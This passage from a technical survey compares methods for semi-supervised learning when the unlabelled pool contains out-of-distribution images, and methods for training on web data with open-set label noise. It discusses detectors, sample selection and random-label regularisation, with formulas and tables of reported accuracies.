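A bias of 0.28 would do no harm if it were the same for every model, because training only responds to differences. What affects training is the gradient of the bias,

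$$\lambda\varepsilon\,(\nabla h_{OOD}-\nabla h_{ID})$$

The first part pushes the model to become more confident about OOD samples, exactly as strongly as in ordinary semi-supervised learning. The second part pushes it to become less confident about ID samples. The following made-up figures show how this can lead to the wrong model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True loss on the target distribution | 0.30 | 0.35 |
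| Mean unlabelled loss, ID samples | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mean unlabelled loss, OOD samples | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Expected DeSSL loss, clean pool | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Expected DeSSL loss, 40% OOD | 0.58 | 0.45 |

Model A is better than Model B and has the lower expected training loss when the pool is clean. When the pool is contaminated, Model B has the lower loss because it is more confident about images that belong to none of the classes.

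Schmutz and colleagues leave such mismatches to future work. They did test the modified FixMatch on STL-10, whose unlabelled pool includes animals and vehicles from outside its ten classes, and the correction raised accuracy from 92.6% to 93.2%. But they ran this test only once and did not vary the contamination, so the result is weak evidence that the method tolerates OOD images.

Statisticians can correct for labelling that isn't completely random. *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024), for example, allows the chance of having a label to depend on the input but requires it to be above zero for every input. Images from a class that nobody has labelled have no chance of a label, so reweighting the labelled images can't represent them. Correcting for contamination requires weighting the unlabelled images instead.

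The right weight for an unlabelled image is $P(\text{ID} \mid x)/(1-\varepsilon)$, by the same argument as for a contaminated training pool. This weight makes the mean unlabelled loss equal to $h_{ID}$ again, so the DeSSL loss is unbiased. If no input could be both ID and OOD, every ID image would have the same weight and every OOD image a weight of zero, which is the same as filtering out the OOD images. The unbiased objective therefore depends on detecting OOD samples.

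An imperfect detector removes only part of the bias. One that removes 90% of the OOD images and 10% of the ID images would reduce the contamination from 40% to about 7%. The bias would fall from 0.28 to about 0.05 if the images that pass were typical of their kind, but they probably aren't. A detector that removes images with uncertain predictions also lowers the mean unlabelled loss of the remaining ID images, while the correction still uses all the labelled images.

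The algebra suggests applying the same detector to the labelled images in the correction term. The ID parts then cancel even if the detector wrongly removes some ID images, and only the OOD images it misses cause bias. This requires the detector to treat labelled and unlabelled ID images alike, which is doubtful if it uses the confidence of a network already fitted to the labels.

### Another meaning of "unbiased"

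In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. *Towards Unbiased Training in Federated Open-world Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) considers clients whose unlabelled data include unseen classes, meaning classes absent from the labelled data. When a server combines the clients' models, a class held by several clients tends to have more influence than one held by a single client. The paper's method, FedoSSL, reduces this imbalance. "Unbiased" in the title refers to this more equal treatment of classes, not to an expected training loss that equals the true loss. The model is meant to learn the unseen classes, so they aren't contamination in this setting.

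## Detecting outliers among unlabelled images during training

To weight the unlabelled images in a contaminated pool correctly, we need to know how likely each one is to be ID. In semi-supervised learning, the detector that estimates this has to learn from the same few labels and contaminated pool as the classifier. The labelled images show the target classes but include no outliers, as OOD images are usually called in this literature. If the only four labelled horses are all seen from the side, the detector may reject a horse facing the camera as well as actual outliers such as trucks.

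A good detector needs good features, which the network has to learn mostly from the unlabelled pool, but using the pool safely requires a good detector. In *SCOMatch*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe one result as "overtrusting", in which a method fits a boundary around a few labelled images, then refines it with pseudo-labels that depend on the same boundary. In *IOMatch*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2023) add that the classifier never learns from in-distribution images that the detector wrongly rejects, which makes these errors hard to correct.

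### One-versus-all classifiers in OpenMatch

*OpenMatch* (Saito, Kim and Saenko, 2021) combines FixMatch with a detector that needs no labelled outliers. Its network has a shared feature extractor whose output goes to two parts. One is an ordinary classifier, whose probabilities for the $K$ target classes must sum to 1 even when the image belongs to none of them. The other is a set of $K$ one-versus-all classifiers. Each separately gives a probability $o_k$ that the image belongs to class $k$, so all of them can give an outlier a low score.

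For a labelled image of class $y$, the detector's loss is

$$-\log o_y - \min_{k \neq y} \log(1-o_k)$$

The first term raises the score for the right class. The second lowers the highest score among the wrong classes, which belongs to the class the detector most confuses with the right one.

Two more losses use the unlabelled images. One pushes every score towards 0 or 1, and the other penalises differences between the scores for two random crops of the same image. This consistency loss compares the scores without turning them into a pseudo-label, so it doesn't force a truck into any class. With 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10, it raised the detector's AUROC from about 0.61 to 0.81 before the network used any pseudo-labels.

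The full procedure is as follows:

1. For the first 10 of 512 rounds, train the classifier on the labelled images and the detector with all three losses.
2. After each round from then on, find the most probable class for every unlabelled image.
3. Look up the one-versus-all score for that class. If it is below 0.5, treat the image as an outlier.
4. In the next round, apply the FixMatch loss to the remaining images only. FixMatch still requires the classifier's confidence to reach its own threshold.

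Suppose the classifier gives a truck probabilities of 0.6 for horse, 0.3 for deer and 0.1 for dog, and the one-versus-all scores for those classes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. OpenMatch checks only the horse score and rejects the truck. It would also reject a real horse with a horse score of 0.45. Rejected images still contribute to the detector's losses, but the classifier gets no pseudo-labels from them.

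Saito and colleagues tested OpenMatch on the six-animal task with all ten CIFAR-10 classes in the pool, so about 40% of the pool was outliers. With 100 labels per class, its error rate was 7.1%, compared with 29.8% for FixMatch and 30.5% for training on the labels alone. But in *SSB*, Fan, Kukleva and colleagues (2023) later got an error rate of 8.7% from FixMatch with half as many labels, so most of OpenMatch's apparent advantage came from a weak baseline. Saito and colleagues had used smaller unlabelled batches than usual to save computation, which may have affected FixMatch more than OpenMatch.

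### When filtering is worse than doing nothing

Li, Qi and colleagues compared the methods using the same network and data splits. The table gives percentage accuracies for FixMatch, which has no outlier detector, OpenMatch, which filters out the outliers, and their own method, IOMatch, which reuses them. The first two rows are for CIFAR-10 and the others are for CIFAR-100. Each figure is the best accuracy at any point in training, averaged over three runs.

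| Target classes | Contamination rate | Labels per class | FixMatch | OpenMatch | IOMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 4 | 81.6 | 43.6 | 89.7 |
| 6 | 40% | 25 | 92.9 | 66.3 | 93.9 |
| 20 | 80% | 4 | 46.3 | 37.5 | 53.7 |
| 20 | 80% | 25 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 67.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 4 | 48.9 | 33.7 | 56.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| 80 | 20% | 4 | 43.1 | 28.5 | 50.8 |
| 80 | 20% | 25 | 64.4 | 61.2 | 64.8 |

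OpenMatch is less accurate than FixMatch in every row, even when four fifths of the pool are outliers. IOMatch is 7 to 8 percentage points better than FixMatch with four labels per class, but at most 1 point better with 25, which is close to the variation between runs.

Fan and colleagues measured how many images a detector of this kind keeps. With 25 labels per class, the CIFAR-10 pool contains 29,850 animals and 20,000 vehicles. The detector kept only 0.29% of the pool, or about 145 images. About 95% of these were animals, so the filter almost eliminated the contamination, but it also discarded 99.5% of the animals. The resulting classifier was 47.2% accurate, compared with 91.7% for an otherwise identical network that selected images by the classifier's confidence instead of a detector. Elsewhere in the paper, the accuracy of what seems to be the same filtered network is 78.5%, so the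 size of the loss is uncertain, but both figures are far below 91.7%.

Filtering can stop being harmful quite abruptly as the number of labels increases. In Fan and colleagues' tests, OpenMatch's accuracy rose from 54.9% with 25 labels per class to 91.3% with 50, while FixMatch stayed between 91% and 92%. Over the same range, the AUROC of OpenMatch's detector for vehicles rose from 0.62 to 0.99. With 50 labels per class, then, the filter neither reduced accuracy nor improved it. Saito and colleagues did find a gain on 20 ImageNet classes, with about 130 labels per class and a contamination rate of about 38%. OpenMatch had an error of 10.4%, compared with 12.9% for FixMatch, although their FixMatch results may again have been weak.

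False rejections also depend on where the threshold is. If a detector gives most horses a score of 0.45 and most trucks 0.2, it ranks them almost perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects nearly all of both. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (Yuan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaliMatch (Bae and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the classifier and the detector together to address overconfident scores. With good calibration, half of the images with a score of 0.5 would be ID, so the threshold would have a clear meaning. But rescaling the scores doesn't help if the ranking is bad. The detector that rejected 99.5% of the animals had an AUROC of only 0.58, so no threshold would have separated the two groups well.

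### Giving outliers a class of their own

IOMatch avoids a final decision about each image by giving it a probability of being an outlier. Let $p_k$ be the ordinary classifier's probability for class $k$ and $o_k$ the one-versus-all score, as before. IOMatch multiplies them to get the probability of each target class, and assigns the rest to an extra class for outliers:

$$q_k = p_k\,o_k, \qquad q_{K+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,(1-o_k)$$

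For the truck in the earlier example, this gives 0.18 for horse, 0.06 for deer, 0.01 for dog and 0.75 for outlier. Another classifier, with $K+1$ outputs, is then trained to output these probabilities for a heavily altered version of the truck image. Its training uses every unlabelled image whose largest probability is above 0.5.

The ordinary classifier still trains only on images for which its confidence is above 0.95 and the outlier probability is below 0.5. But an image that fails this test can still improve the shared features through the other classifier. If it really belongs to a known class, such as horse, it may pass later, when the estimates are better.

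IOMatch's advantage over FixMatch isn't mainly due to its handling of outliers. When Li, Qi and colleagues removed all the outliers from the pool in the test with 50 target classes, IOMatch reached 55.9% accuracy with four labels per class and FixMatch 45.6%, so most of the gap remained. They explain that IOMatch also learns from ID images that FixMatch ignores because its predictions for them are too uncertain. With 25 labels per class, adding the outliers lowered IOMatch's accuracy from 73.3% to 69.8%, almost as large a loss as FixMatch's.

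SCOMatch also has an outlier class, but it collects training examples for that class during training. At each step, it compares the unlabelled images in the batch by their highest probability for any target class, and adds the image with the lowest value to a queue. The queue holds eight images per target class, so 48 for the animal task, and the oldest image leaves when a new one enters. SCOMatch draws images from the queue at random and trains on them as if a person had labelled them "outlier". It then gives pseudo-labels to the rest of the pool, with "outlier" as one of the possible labels.

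A wrongly selected animal image can do only limited damage, because it leaves the queue after 48 steps unless SCOMatch selects it again. Wang and colleagues found that the queue contained many ID images early in training but quickly became cleaner. With 25 labels per class on the animal task, SCOMatch reached 94.1%, about 2 points more than FixMatch. With 55 target classes from CIFAR-100, SCOMatch reached 71.1% and FixMatch 69.9%, a difference no larger than the variation between SCOMatch's runs.

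### Keeping outliers in training

Fan and colleagues' method, SSB, trains the classifier on the pseudo-label of every unlabelled image it classifies with at least 0.95 confidence, even if the image is an outlier. In the animal task, this selected 92% of the animals in the pool, compared with 0.47% for the detector, but it also selected nearly all the vehicles, which were the outliers.

SSB also has a one-versus-all detector, but uses it only after training, to reject unfamiliar inputs. The classifier and detector need different features, because the classifier learns to group trucks with horses while the detector learns to separate them. Fan and colleagues therefore put a small two-layer network between the shared features and each of them. Without these networks, letting the outliers into the classifier's training lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.63. Adding the networks raised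 it to 0.95 and made the classifier slightly more accurate.

The detector also learns from unlabelled images with very low scores. If an image's score for "horse" is below 0.01, it becomes an example of something that isn't a horse. Such a label is less likely to be wrong than an ordinary pseudo-label, since it is easier to name one class that an image doesn't belong to than the class it does. Training on these negative examples raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 but had almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

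Fan and colleagues also claim that the outliers improve the classifier. When they used the true labels to keep the vehicles out of the pseudo-label loss, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 88.3%. They suggest that outliers act as extra variations on the target classes, and show CIFAR-100 images with sea in the background that the classifier had labelled "sea". This explanation is plausible for those images, but less so for trucks labelled as horses. The drop in accuracy comes from a single data split, and it conflicts with the test on 50 classes, where removing the outliers raised FixMatch's accuracy by 1.7 points with four labels per class and by 3.8 points with 25.

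On the six-animal task from the DS3L paper, with 400 labels per class and 60% contamination, Fan and colleagues report 90.6% for SSB and 76.9% for DS3L. Much of that gap probably comes from FixMatch's heavy image alterations, which SSB uses and the original DS3L did not use.

Outliers can also help the network learn features without any class label. Li, Qi and colleagues rotated each unlabelled image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to predict the angle. The correct angle is known even for outliers, so this task can't reinforce a wrong class. Adding this task to IOMatch raised accuracy on the 50-class task from 56.1% to 58.9% with four labels per class and from 69.8% to 71.5% with 25. The rotated images also included in-distribution ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the outliers.

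Another option is to keep only the outliers that seem useful. In *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compute the average gradient of the labelled images and keep the unlabelled images whose gradients are closest to it. Their method, WiseOpen, uses the distance between gradients, whereas DS3L uses their direction. If the labelled gradient is (1, 0), an image with gradient (0.1, 0) is closer to it than one with gradient (2, 1), although the second would lower the labelled loss more. The rule therefore tends to exclude disruptive images, but it can favour images from which the classifier learns very little. Computing a gradient for every image is also slow, so the paper offers two faster versions. One updates the selection less often, and the other selects images by their loss.

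In their example with 120 classes of small ImageNet images and 50 labels per class, OpenMatch was more accurate than training on the labelled images alone, and adding the loss-based selection improved accuracy further. They also prove that images with gradients close to the true one help the model generalise. But they assume this closeness for the "friendly" images, and in practice the true gradient has to be estimated from the few labelled images. Selection by gradient therefore has the same circularity problem as an outlier detector.

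### Detection and accuracy can diverge

Wang and colleagues list both the accuracy on animals and the AUROC for detecting vehicles, with 25 labels per class and 40% contamination:

| Method | Use of suspected outliers | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | No detector | 91.9% | 0.37 |
| MTCF | Filters them out | 71.9% | 0.92 |
| OpenMatch | Filters them out | 54.9% | 0.62 |
| SSB | Keeps confident ones under target labels | 91.7% | 0.99 |
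| IOMatch | Gives them their own class | 93.0% | 0.54 |
| SCOMatch | Gives them their own class | 94.1% | 1.00 |

The figures for the first four methods match those of Fan and colleagues, so small differences between the rows may come from differences in training. The larger differences between rows show that a good detector doesn't guarantee an accurate classifier. MTCF, an earlier filtering method, ranked vehicles and animals well but was 20 points less accurate than FixMatch.

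FixMatch's AUROC of 0.37 is worse than random, which means that it usually assigned higher confidence to vehicles than to animals. It still classified the animals well. The accuracy test contains no vehicles, so a network can classify every truck as a horse without losing accuracy, as long as it classifies animals the same way. IOMatch's AUROC may understate its ability to detect outliers. Li, Qi and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 79% over the six animals and the outlier class, which would be surprising if IOMatch detected outliers almost at random.

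### Disagreement between classifiers

Most detectors treat uncertainty as a sign that an image is an outlier. With few labels, the classifier is also uncertain about many ID images, so these detectors wrongly reject some of them. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diversify and Conquer*, use disagreement between several classifiers instead. They first trained separate networks with the same starting parameters and labelled images, but gave each a different set of 20,000 unlabelled images, half of them outliers. The networks mostly agreed about ID images and often disagreed about outliers. A likely reason is that the labelled images train every network to classify horses as horses, but don't determine whether it classifies a truck as a horse or a deer.

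Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so the method puts several classifiers on one shared feature extractor. Each classifier learns from the labels and from its own pseudo-labels. An extra loss makes the classifiers' predictions on the unlabelled images as statistically independent as possible. This loss updates only the classifiers, because applying it to the shared features could make training unstable.

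The score for an image is the average, over all pairs of classifiers, of

$$e^{-\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert_1}$$

where the exponent is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. If two classifiers give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the score is $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. If they give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is $e^{-1.6}$, or 0.20. After rescaling, the scores become weights in the FixMatch loss, so the method down-weights suspected outliers instead of removing them.

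Kong and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods, including when labels are scarce. But disagreement between the classifiers is an imperfect sign of an outlier. They could disagree as much about a horse unlike any of the labelled ones as they do about a truck, and they might agree on a truck that strongly resembles one animal.

### Outliers and rare classes together

The methods above assume that the target classes are about equally common in the pool. If they aren't, images from a rare class can look like outliers because the network has trained on so few of them. Fan and colleagues expect SSB to have this problem.

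Yuan and colleagues studied unlabelled pools that contain outliers and have many images of some target classes but few of others, while the labelled set is balanced. They found that the common classes take up most of the feature space and squeeze the rare ones together. Their method spaces the centres of the target classes evenly around a central point and moves images that fit no class towards that point.

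To find those images, a classifier gives each of the $C$ target classes an amount of evidence $e_c$, which can be zero but not negative. The uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{C}{\sum_c (e_c+1)}$$

With ten classes and no evidence for any of them, $u$ is 1. If the evidence totals 40, $u$ is 0.2, whether the evidence is all for one class or split equally between two. An image that could be either a cat or a dog therefore doesn't count as an outlier merely because the classifier can't choose between them. It might if the detector used the highest class probability instead.

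The method also weights some pseudo-labelled images up to twice as heavily as normal, choosing them by a rule that favours rare classes. In tests on five image datasets, its largest gain over earlier methods was 3.25%. That is small compared with the differences of 20 points or more caused by false rejections in the animal task.

### What C-Score measures

A classifier's final accuracy doesn't show what happened to the outliers during training, so the C-Score study also tracked several quantities. One is the average uncertainty of the predictions on unlabelled images. Another is semantic drift, the distance between the average output for a class's labelled images and that for its pseudo-labelled images. A third is whether the labelled and unlabelled losses change the last layer's weights in the same direction.

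The measure that responded most clearly to contamination was the class concentration index (CCI). It averages the predicted probabilities over a batch of unlabelled images to get a share $\bar p_c$ for each of the $K$ classes, then measures how far these shares are from equal:

$$\text{CCI} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \log(K\,\bar p_c)$$

The CCI is 0 if all classes have equal shares and about 2.3 if one of ten classes gets everything. When Chen, Fu and colleagues added house numbers to the CIFAR-10 pool until they made up half of it, FixMatch's accuracy barely changed, but its CCI rose from 0.14 to 0.55. The CCI would be 0.63 if the ID images were spread evenly across the classes and every house number received the same pseudo-label. The network was therefore probably assigning most of the house numbers to one or two classes, which the accuracy alone would not have shown.

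The rise in the CCI doesn't establish the hidden degradation they infer from it, because the index includes the outliers themselves and would rise even if the network treated every ID image exactly as before. The index also doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. CIFAR-100 images at the same contamination rate reduced accuracy much more but raised the CCI only to 0.23, probably because they resemble many different target classes. Drift and gradient direction barely changed in either case.

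The reported accuracies are the best reached at any point in training, whereas the other quantities are averages over the last ten rounds. If a network got worse late in training, its internal measures would deteriorate but its reported accuracy would look stable, even if its actual accuracy had fallen.

Chen, Fu and colleagues also used the true labels to compare how often outliers and ID images passed the confidence threshold. With FixMatch, outliers from every source passed less than 5% as often as ID images. This is hard to reconcile with Fan and colleagues' finding that nearly all the vehicles passed a threshold of 0.95. Textures also passed slightly more often than CIFAR-100 images, which doesn't support the explanation that the threshold blocks textures better.

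At 10% contamination, FixMatch was 3 to 5 points more accurate with each of the four far-OOD sources tested (house numbers, handwritten digits, random noise and textures) than with the clean pool. Each gain is within the variation between runs, and all four comparisons use the same five clean runs, which may have had low accuracy by chance. The results are consistent with a small benefit from a few outliers, but confirming it would require more clean runs.

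## Web images whose true class is not on the label list

A web search for "cat" returns mostly cats, but also some dogs and the occasional leopard, and a program that collects the results labels them all "cat". If the task's label list includes dogs but not leopards, the leopards are open-set noise, because their true class is not on the list, while the dogs are closed-set noise. The terms come from *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018). Unlike images in an unlabelled pool, web images collected this way come with a label, which is evidence about the image even when it is wrong.

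Relabelling can correct a mislabelled image only if its true class is on the label list. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, tested a method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class and corrects for it. The method raised accuracy from 78.3% to 84.5% when some CIFAR-10 classes carried the labels of similar classes, but lowered it from 88.5% to 85.5% when 40% of the images came from CIFAR-100 instead.

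The mix of open-set and closed-set noise depends on where the images come from. In the WebVision audit by Albert and colleagues, open-set images outnumbered closed-set ones by more than four to one. Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs, contains only closed-set noise, according to *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2022). Its images came from a clothing database, so a search was unlikely to return anything but clothing.

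### Small-loss selection

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. Correctly labelled images of cats share features, so training on one lowers the loss on the others, whereas the network has to memorise many of the wrong labels one by one. Small-loss selection trains briefly on all the samples, then keeps those with the lowest loss and treats the rest as noise. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes a well-known version, Co-teaching, in which two networks train side by side and each learns from the samples the other has selected.

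A high loss can also mean that a correct sample is hard to learn. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label, so four images labelled "cat" might have these values early in training:

| Image | Probability of "cat" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Leopard | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Hairless cat | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |

A threshold of 1 rejects the hairless cat, and a threshold of 2 accepts the leopard. No threshold keeps both cats and rejects both other animals. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes the same trade-off and tries to avoid it by tracking how the network's confidence in a label changes during training.

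The trade-off between keeping correctly labelled images and excluding mislabelled ones can be severe. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025), 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and the errors depended on what the image looked like. After 10 epochs (passes through the data), the most lenient of three thresholds selected 41% of the correctly labelled images, but only 62% of the images it selected had correct labels, barely more than the 60% expected from random selection. After 60 epochs, 79% of the selected images had correct labels, but the threshold selected only 18% of the correctly labelled images. Rare classes are at particular risk. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), small-loss selection on skin images discarded every correctly labelled image of two uncommon classes.

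Easy images can matter more than hard ones, though. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) built a detector on features a network learned without labels, where a flat boundary separates most open-set images from the rest. They tested it on a set of photographs in which wrong results from web searches replaced 20% of the images. Dropping the images flagged by a small-loss method raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.5%. The new detector was better at ranking wrong images above correct ones, but using it raised accuracy to only 58.6%. It rejected some correct images of objects on plain black or white backgrounds, probably because the features grouped images by background. Small-loss selection finds these correct images easily. Alternating between the two detectors worked better than using either alone.

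A perfect filter reached 60.2%, so simply dropping wrong images could gain at most about 3 points at this noise level. Small-loss selection had already achieved most of that gain.

### Separating open-set from closed-set noise

The loss shows that the network disagrees with a label, but not whether it has a better one to offer. Albert and colleagues therefore average the label and the network's prediction, and measure how spread out the result is:

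$$-\ln \sum_{c} \left(\frac{y_c + p_c}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the given label and 0 for other classes, and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. If the network confidently predicts the given label, the value is 0. If it confidently predicts a different class, the average has two equal peaks and the value is 0.69. If it assigns equal probability to each of 50 classes, the value is about 1.33. The dog should therefore score around 0.69, and the leopard should score higher if the network's predictions for leopards are uncertain.

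On CIFAR-100 with 20% open-set and 20% closed-set noise, this score detected open-set images with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.81 for the loss. It was slightly worse at detecting closed-set noise (0.85 against 0.87). Relabelling the closed-set images gave an accuracy of 68.1%, which rose to 70.5% when the model was also trained to make undecided predictions on suspected open-set images. Albert and colleagues present this as better than discarding the open-set images, but the 68.1% version kept those images with their wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't show what accuracy dropping them would have given.

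### A method with three outcomes

Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, introduced RSS-MGM, which keeps clean images, relabels some closed-set ones and drops open-set ones. After ten epochs of ordinary training, it processes each batch as follows:

1. Measure how closely the prediction matches the given label, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accept the image as clean if the value is above 0.75.
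2. Also accept the image if the network gives its label a probability above 0.9.
3. Make a mildly and a heavily altered copy of each remaining image. If the network predicts different classes for the two copies, treat the image as open-set noise and drop it.
4. For the other images, measure how far the network's raw score for the top class exceeds that for the runner-up, averaged over both copies. If the margin is above 0.9, replace the label with the average prediction, sharpened to favour the top class. Otherwise, drop the image.

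The dog labelled "cat" fails the first two tests. If the network confidently predicts "dog" for both copies, the method relabels the image. It drops a leopard if the top class switches between "cat" and "dog". But a leopard that the network confidently classifies as a cat passes as clean at the start, so the method is weakest on near-OOD images whose label fits their appearance.

Step 2 appears to do nothing. If $q$ is the probability of the given label, the measure in step 1 (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) simplifies to

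$$\tfrac12\left[(1+q)\log_2(1+q) - q\log_2 q\right]$$

which exceeds 0.75 whenever $q$ is above about 0.58. Any image with $q$ above 0.9 has therefore already passed. Zhao, Xia and colleagues present this step as the way to recover clean images that small-loss selection misses, but with the thresholds they give it can't add any.

They tested the method on three sets of web images, of aircraft types, bird species and car models. More than a quarter of the labels are wrong. The table gives accuracies in per cent. It includes the method from *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which reduces the weight of closed-set images and sets the weight of open-set images to zero. PNP is an earlier method that also separates the two kinds.

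| Method | Aircraft | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.80 | 64.40 | 60.60 |
| Co-teaching | 79.54 | 76.68 | 84.95 |
| PNP | 85.54 | 81.93 | 90.11 |
| RSS-MGM | 85.82 | 82.34 | 90.15 |
| Pan and colleagues | 89.92 | 80.95 | 89.45 |

All the methods, including Co-teaching, which doesn't separate the two kinds of noise, are far better than ordinary training. RSS-MGM beats PNP by about 9 test images of aircraft, 24 of birds and 3 of cars, a lead that could easily be due to chance. On Food101N, a larger and less noisy set of web food pictures, RSS-MGM reached 88.7%, against 84.5% for ordinary training.

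To find out which parts matter, Zhao, Xia and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used a version of CIFAR-100 in which 20 of the 100 classes are off the label list and a fifth of the other images have random labels, for a total noise rate of 36%:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 67.3% |
| No relabelling | 66.5% |
| No selection of clean images (steps 1 and 2) | 65.5% |
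| No margin test (step 4) | 65.4% |
| No open-set test (step 3) | 64.8% |
| Neither step 3 nor step 4 | 65.4% |
| None of the four steps | 62.5% |

Removing only the open-set test did more harm than removing both it and the margin test, probably because the method then relabels open-set images as target classes. That would be worse than not sorting the noisy images at all. Relabelling contributed only 0.8 points, so most of the benefit came from deciding which images to leave out.

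Pan and colleagues found that leaving out too many images also hurts performance. On a similar version of CIFAR-100, their method did best when it marked at most 10% of the images as open-set, although about 20% were. With a higher limit, it dropped more of the useful images in the target classes.

### Random labels on unrelated images

Wei and colleagues found that open-set noise, meaning images that belong to none of the target classes but carry labels from the list, can be useful if the training set already has wrong labels. In their first experiments, 40% of the original CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, and each added image kept the same random label throughout training. Accuracy was higher with enough of these images than with none. Adding images of the target classes with random labels always lowered accuracy, because those labels contradict the correct ones.

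Each batch contained 128 original and 128 added images regardless of the size of the added set, so a larger set gave more variety and fewer repeats without changing the proportion of added images. Wei and colleagues suggest that a network has a limited capacity to memorise and that the added images use up part of it. In support, they found that the network fitted the wrong labels in the original data more slowly when the added set was larger.

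A network can eventually memorise any fixed set of labels, so their method, ODNL, draws new ones in every epoch. It minimises

$$L_{train} + \eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} -\ln f_{\tilde y_j}(\tilde x_j)$$

where $\tilde x_j$ is one of $M$ added images, $\tilde y_j$ is its current random label and $f_{\tilde y_j}$ is the predicted probability of that label. The weight $\eta$ was between 2 and 3.5 in the best CIFAR-10 runs, so the added images counted for more than the original ones.

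Averaged over all possible labels, the added loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability for these images. An older method, outlier exposure, trains for this directly by using a uniform distribution as the target. But with 40% of the labels wrong, outlier exposure reached only 78.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.9% for ordinary training and 86.3% for ODNL. Since outlier exposure and ODNL have the same expected loss, ODNL's gain must come from the randomness of its labels.

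Outlier exposure and ODNL differ in their gradients. Suppose the network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. Under outlier exposure, the gradient with respect to the raw class scores is then zero, so the image has no further effect. Under ODNL, it is −0.9 for the class drawn and +0.1 for each of the others. These gradients average to zero over the ten possible labels, but each one still changes the network's parameters. Wei and colleagues argue that these random steps push the network out of sharp minima, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot, and towards flatter ones. Researchers often associate flatter minima with better accuracy on new data. The paper's direct evidence for flatness is a set of plots of the loss around a few trained networks.

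The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Noise in the original training set | Ordinary training | With ODNL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% random labels | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| 50% random labels | 69.5 | 82.5 |
| Some classes labelled as similar ones | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| 40% wrong labels that depend on the image | 68.4 | 85.4 |
| 40% images from CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

Even without ODNL, replacing 40% of the images with open-set ones did less harm than giving 20% of them random labels. With half the labels wrong, ODNL raised Co-teaching's accuracy from 86.7% to 89.8%, but the gain in the same comparison on CIFAR-100 was only 0.3 points.

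These accuracies are averages over the last five epochs, by which time an unprotected network has memorised many wrong labels. Stopping earlier would avoid some of that damage. On Clothing1M, ODNL's advantage over ordinary training was 4.2 points at the end of training but 2.3 points when each network was tested at its best epoch. Adding ODNL to DivideMix, a stronger method, raised accuracy by about half a point.

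The added images don't have to be varied or even realistic. In one set of tests with 40% wrong labels, ODNL reached 82.0% accuracy with natural photographs, 81.6% with 5,000 CIFAR-100 images and 80.2% with pure random noise. But the labels must be unrelated to the images. In a web search, leopards get the label "cat" because they resemble cats, so the network can learn to classify leopards as cats instead of memorising each one. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for labels of this kind. When the original labels were all correct, they found that adding a small set of open-set images lowered accuracy and adding a large set neither helped nor harmed.

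Later work supports the general idea more than the specific result. Albert and colleagues also gained accuracy by keeping open-set images in training, but with undecided targets instead of random labels. Pan and colleagues report that open-set noise from similar classes considerably lowered an existing method's accuracy. They exclude suspected open-set images from the main classification loss, as do Zhao, Xia and colleagues. None of these studies repeats the experiment by Wei and colleagues, whose only real noisy dataset, Clothing1M, has no open-set noise. Their finding is therefore a reason to add unrelated images when many labels are wrong, but it isn't evidence that the open-set images already in a web collection are harmless.

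### Accuracy and the recognition of unfamiliar images

Researchers usually judge methods for noisy labels by accuracy on the target classes. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether the trained networks could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. This ability matters during training too, because methods such as RSS-MGM rely on the network's predictions to recognise open-set images.

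They trained networks with seven methods and scored test images by their energy, $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$. An image with scores of 8, 1 and 0 has an energy of about −8, and one with scores of 2, 1 and 0 has about −2.4. The higher value counts as stronger evidence that the image is unfamiliar. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, the near-OOD images came from CIFAR-10 and the far-OOD images from five other datasets:

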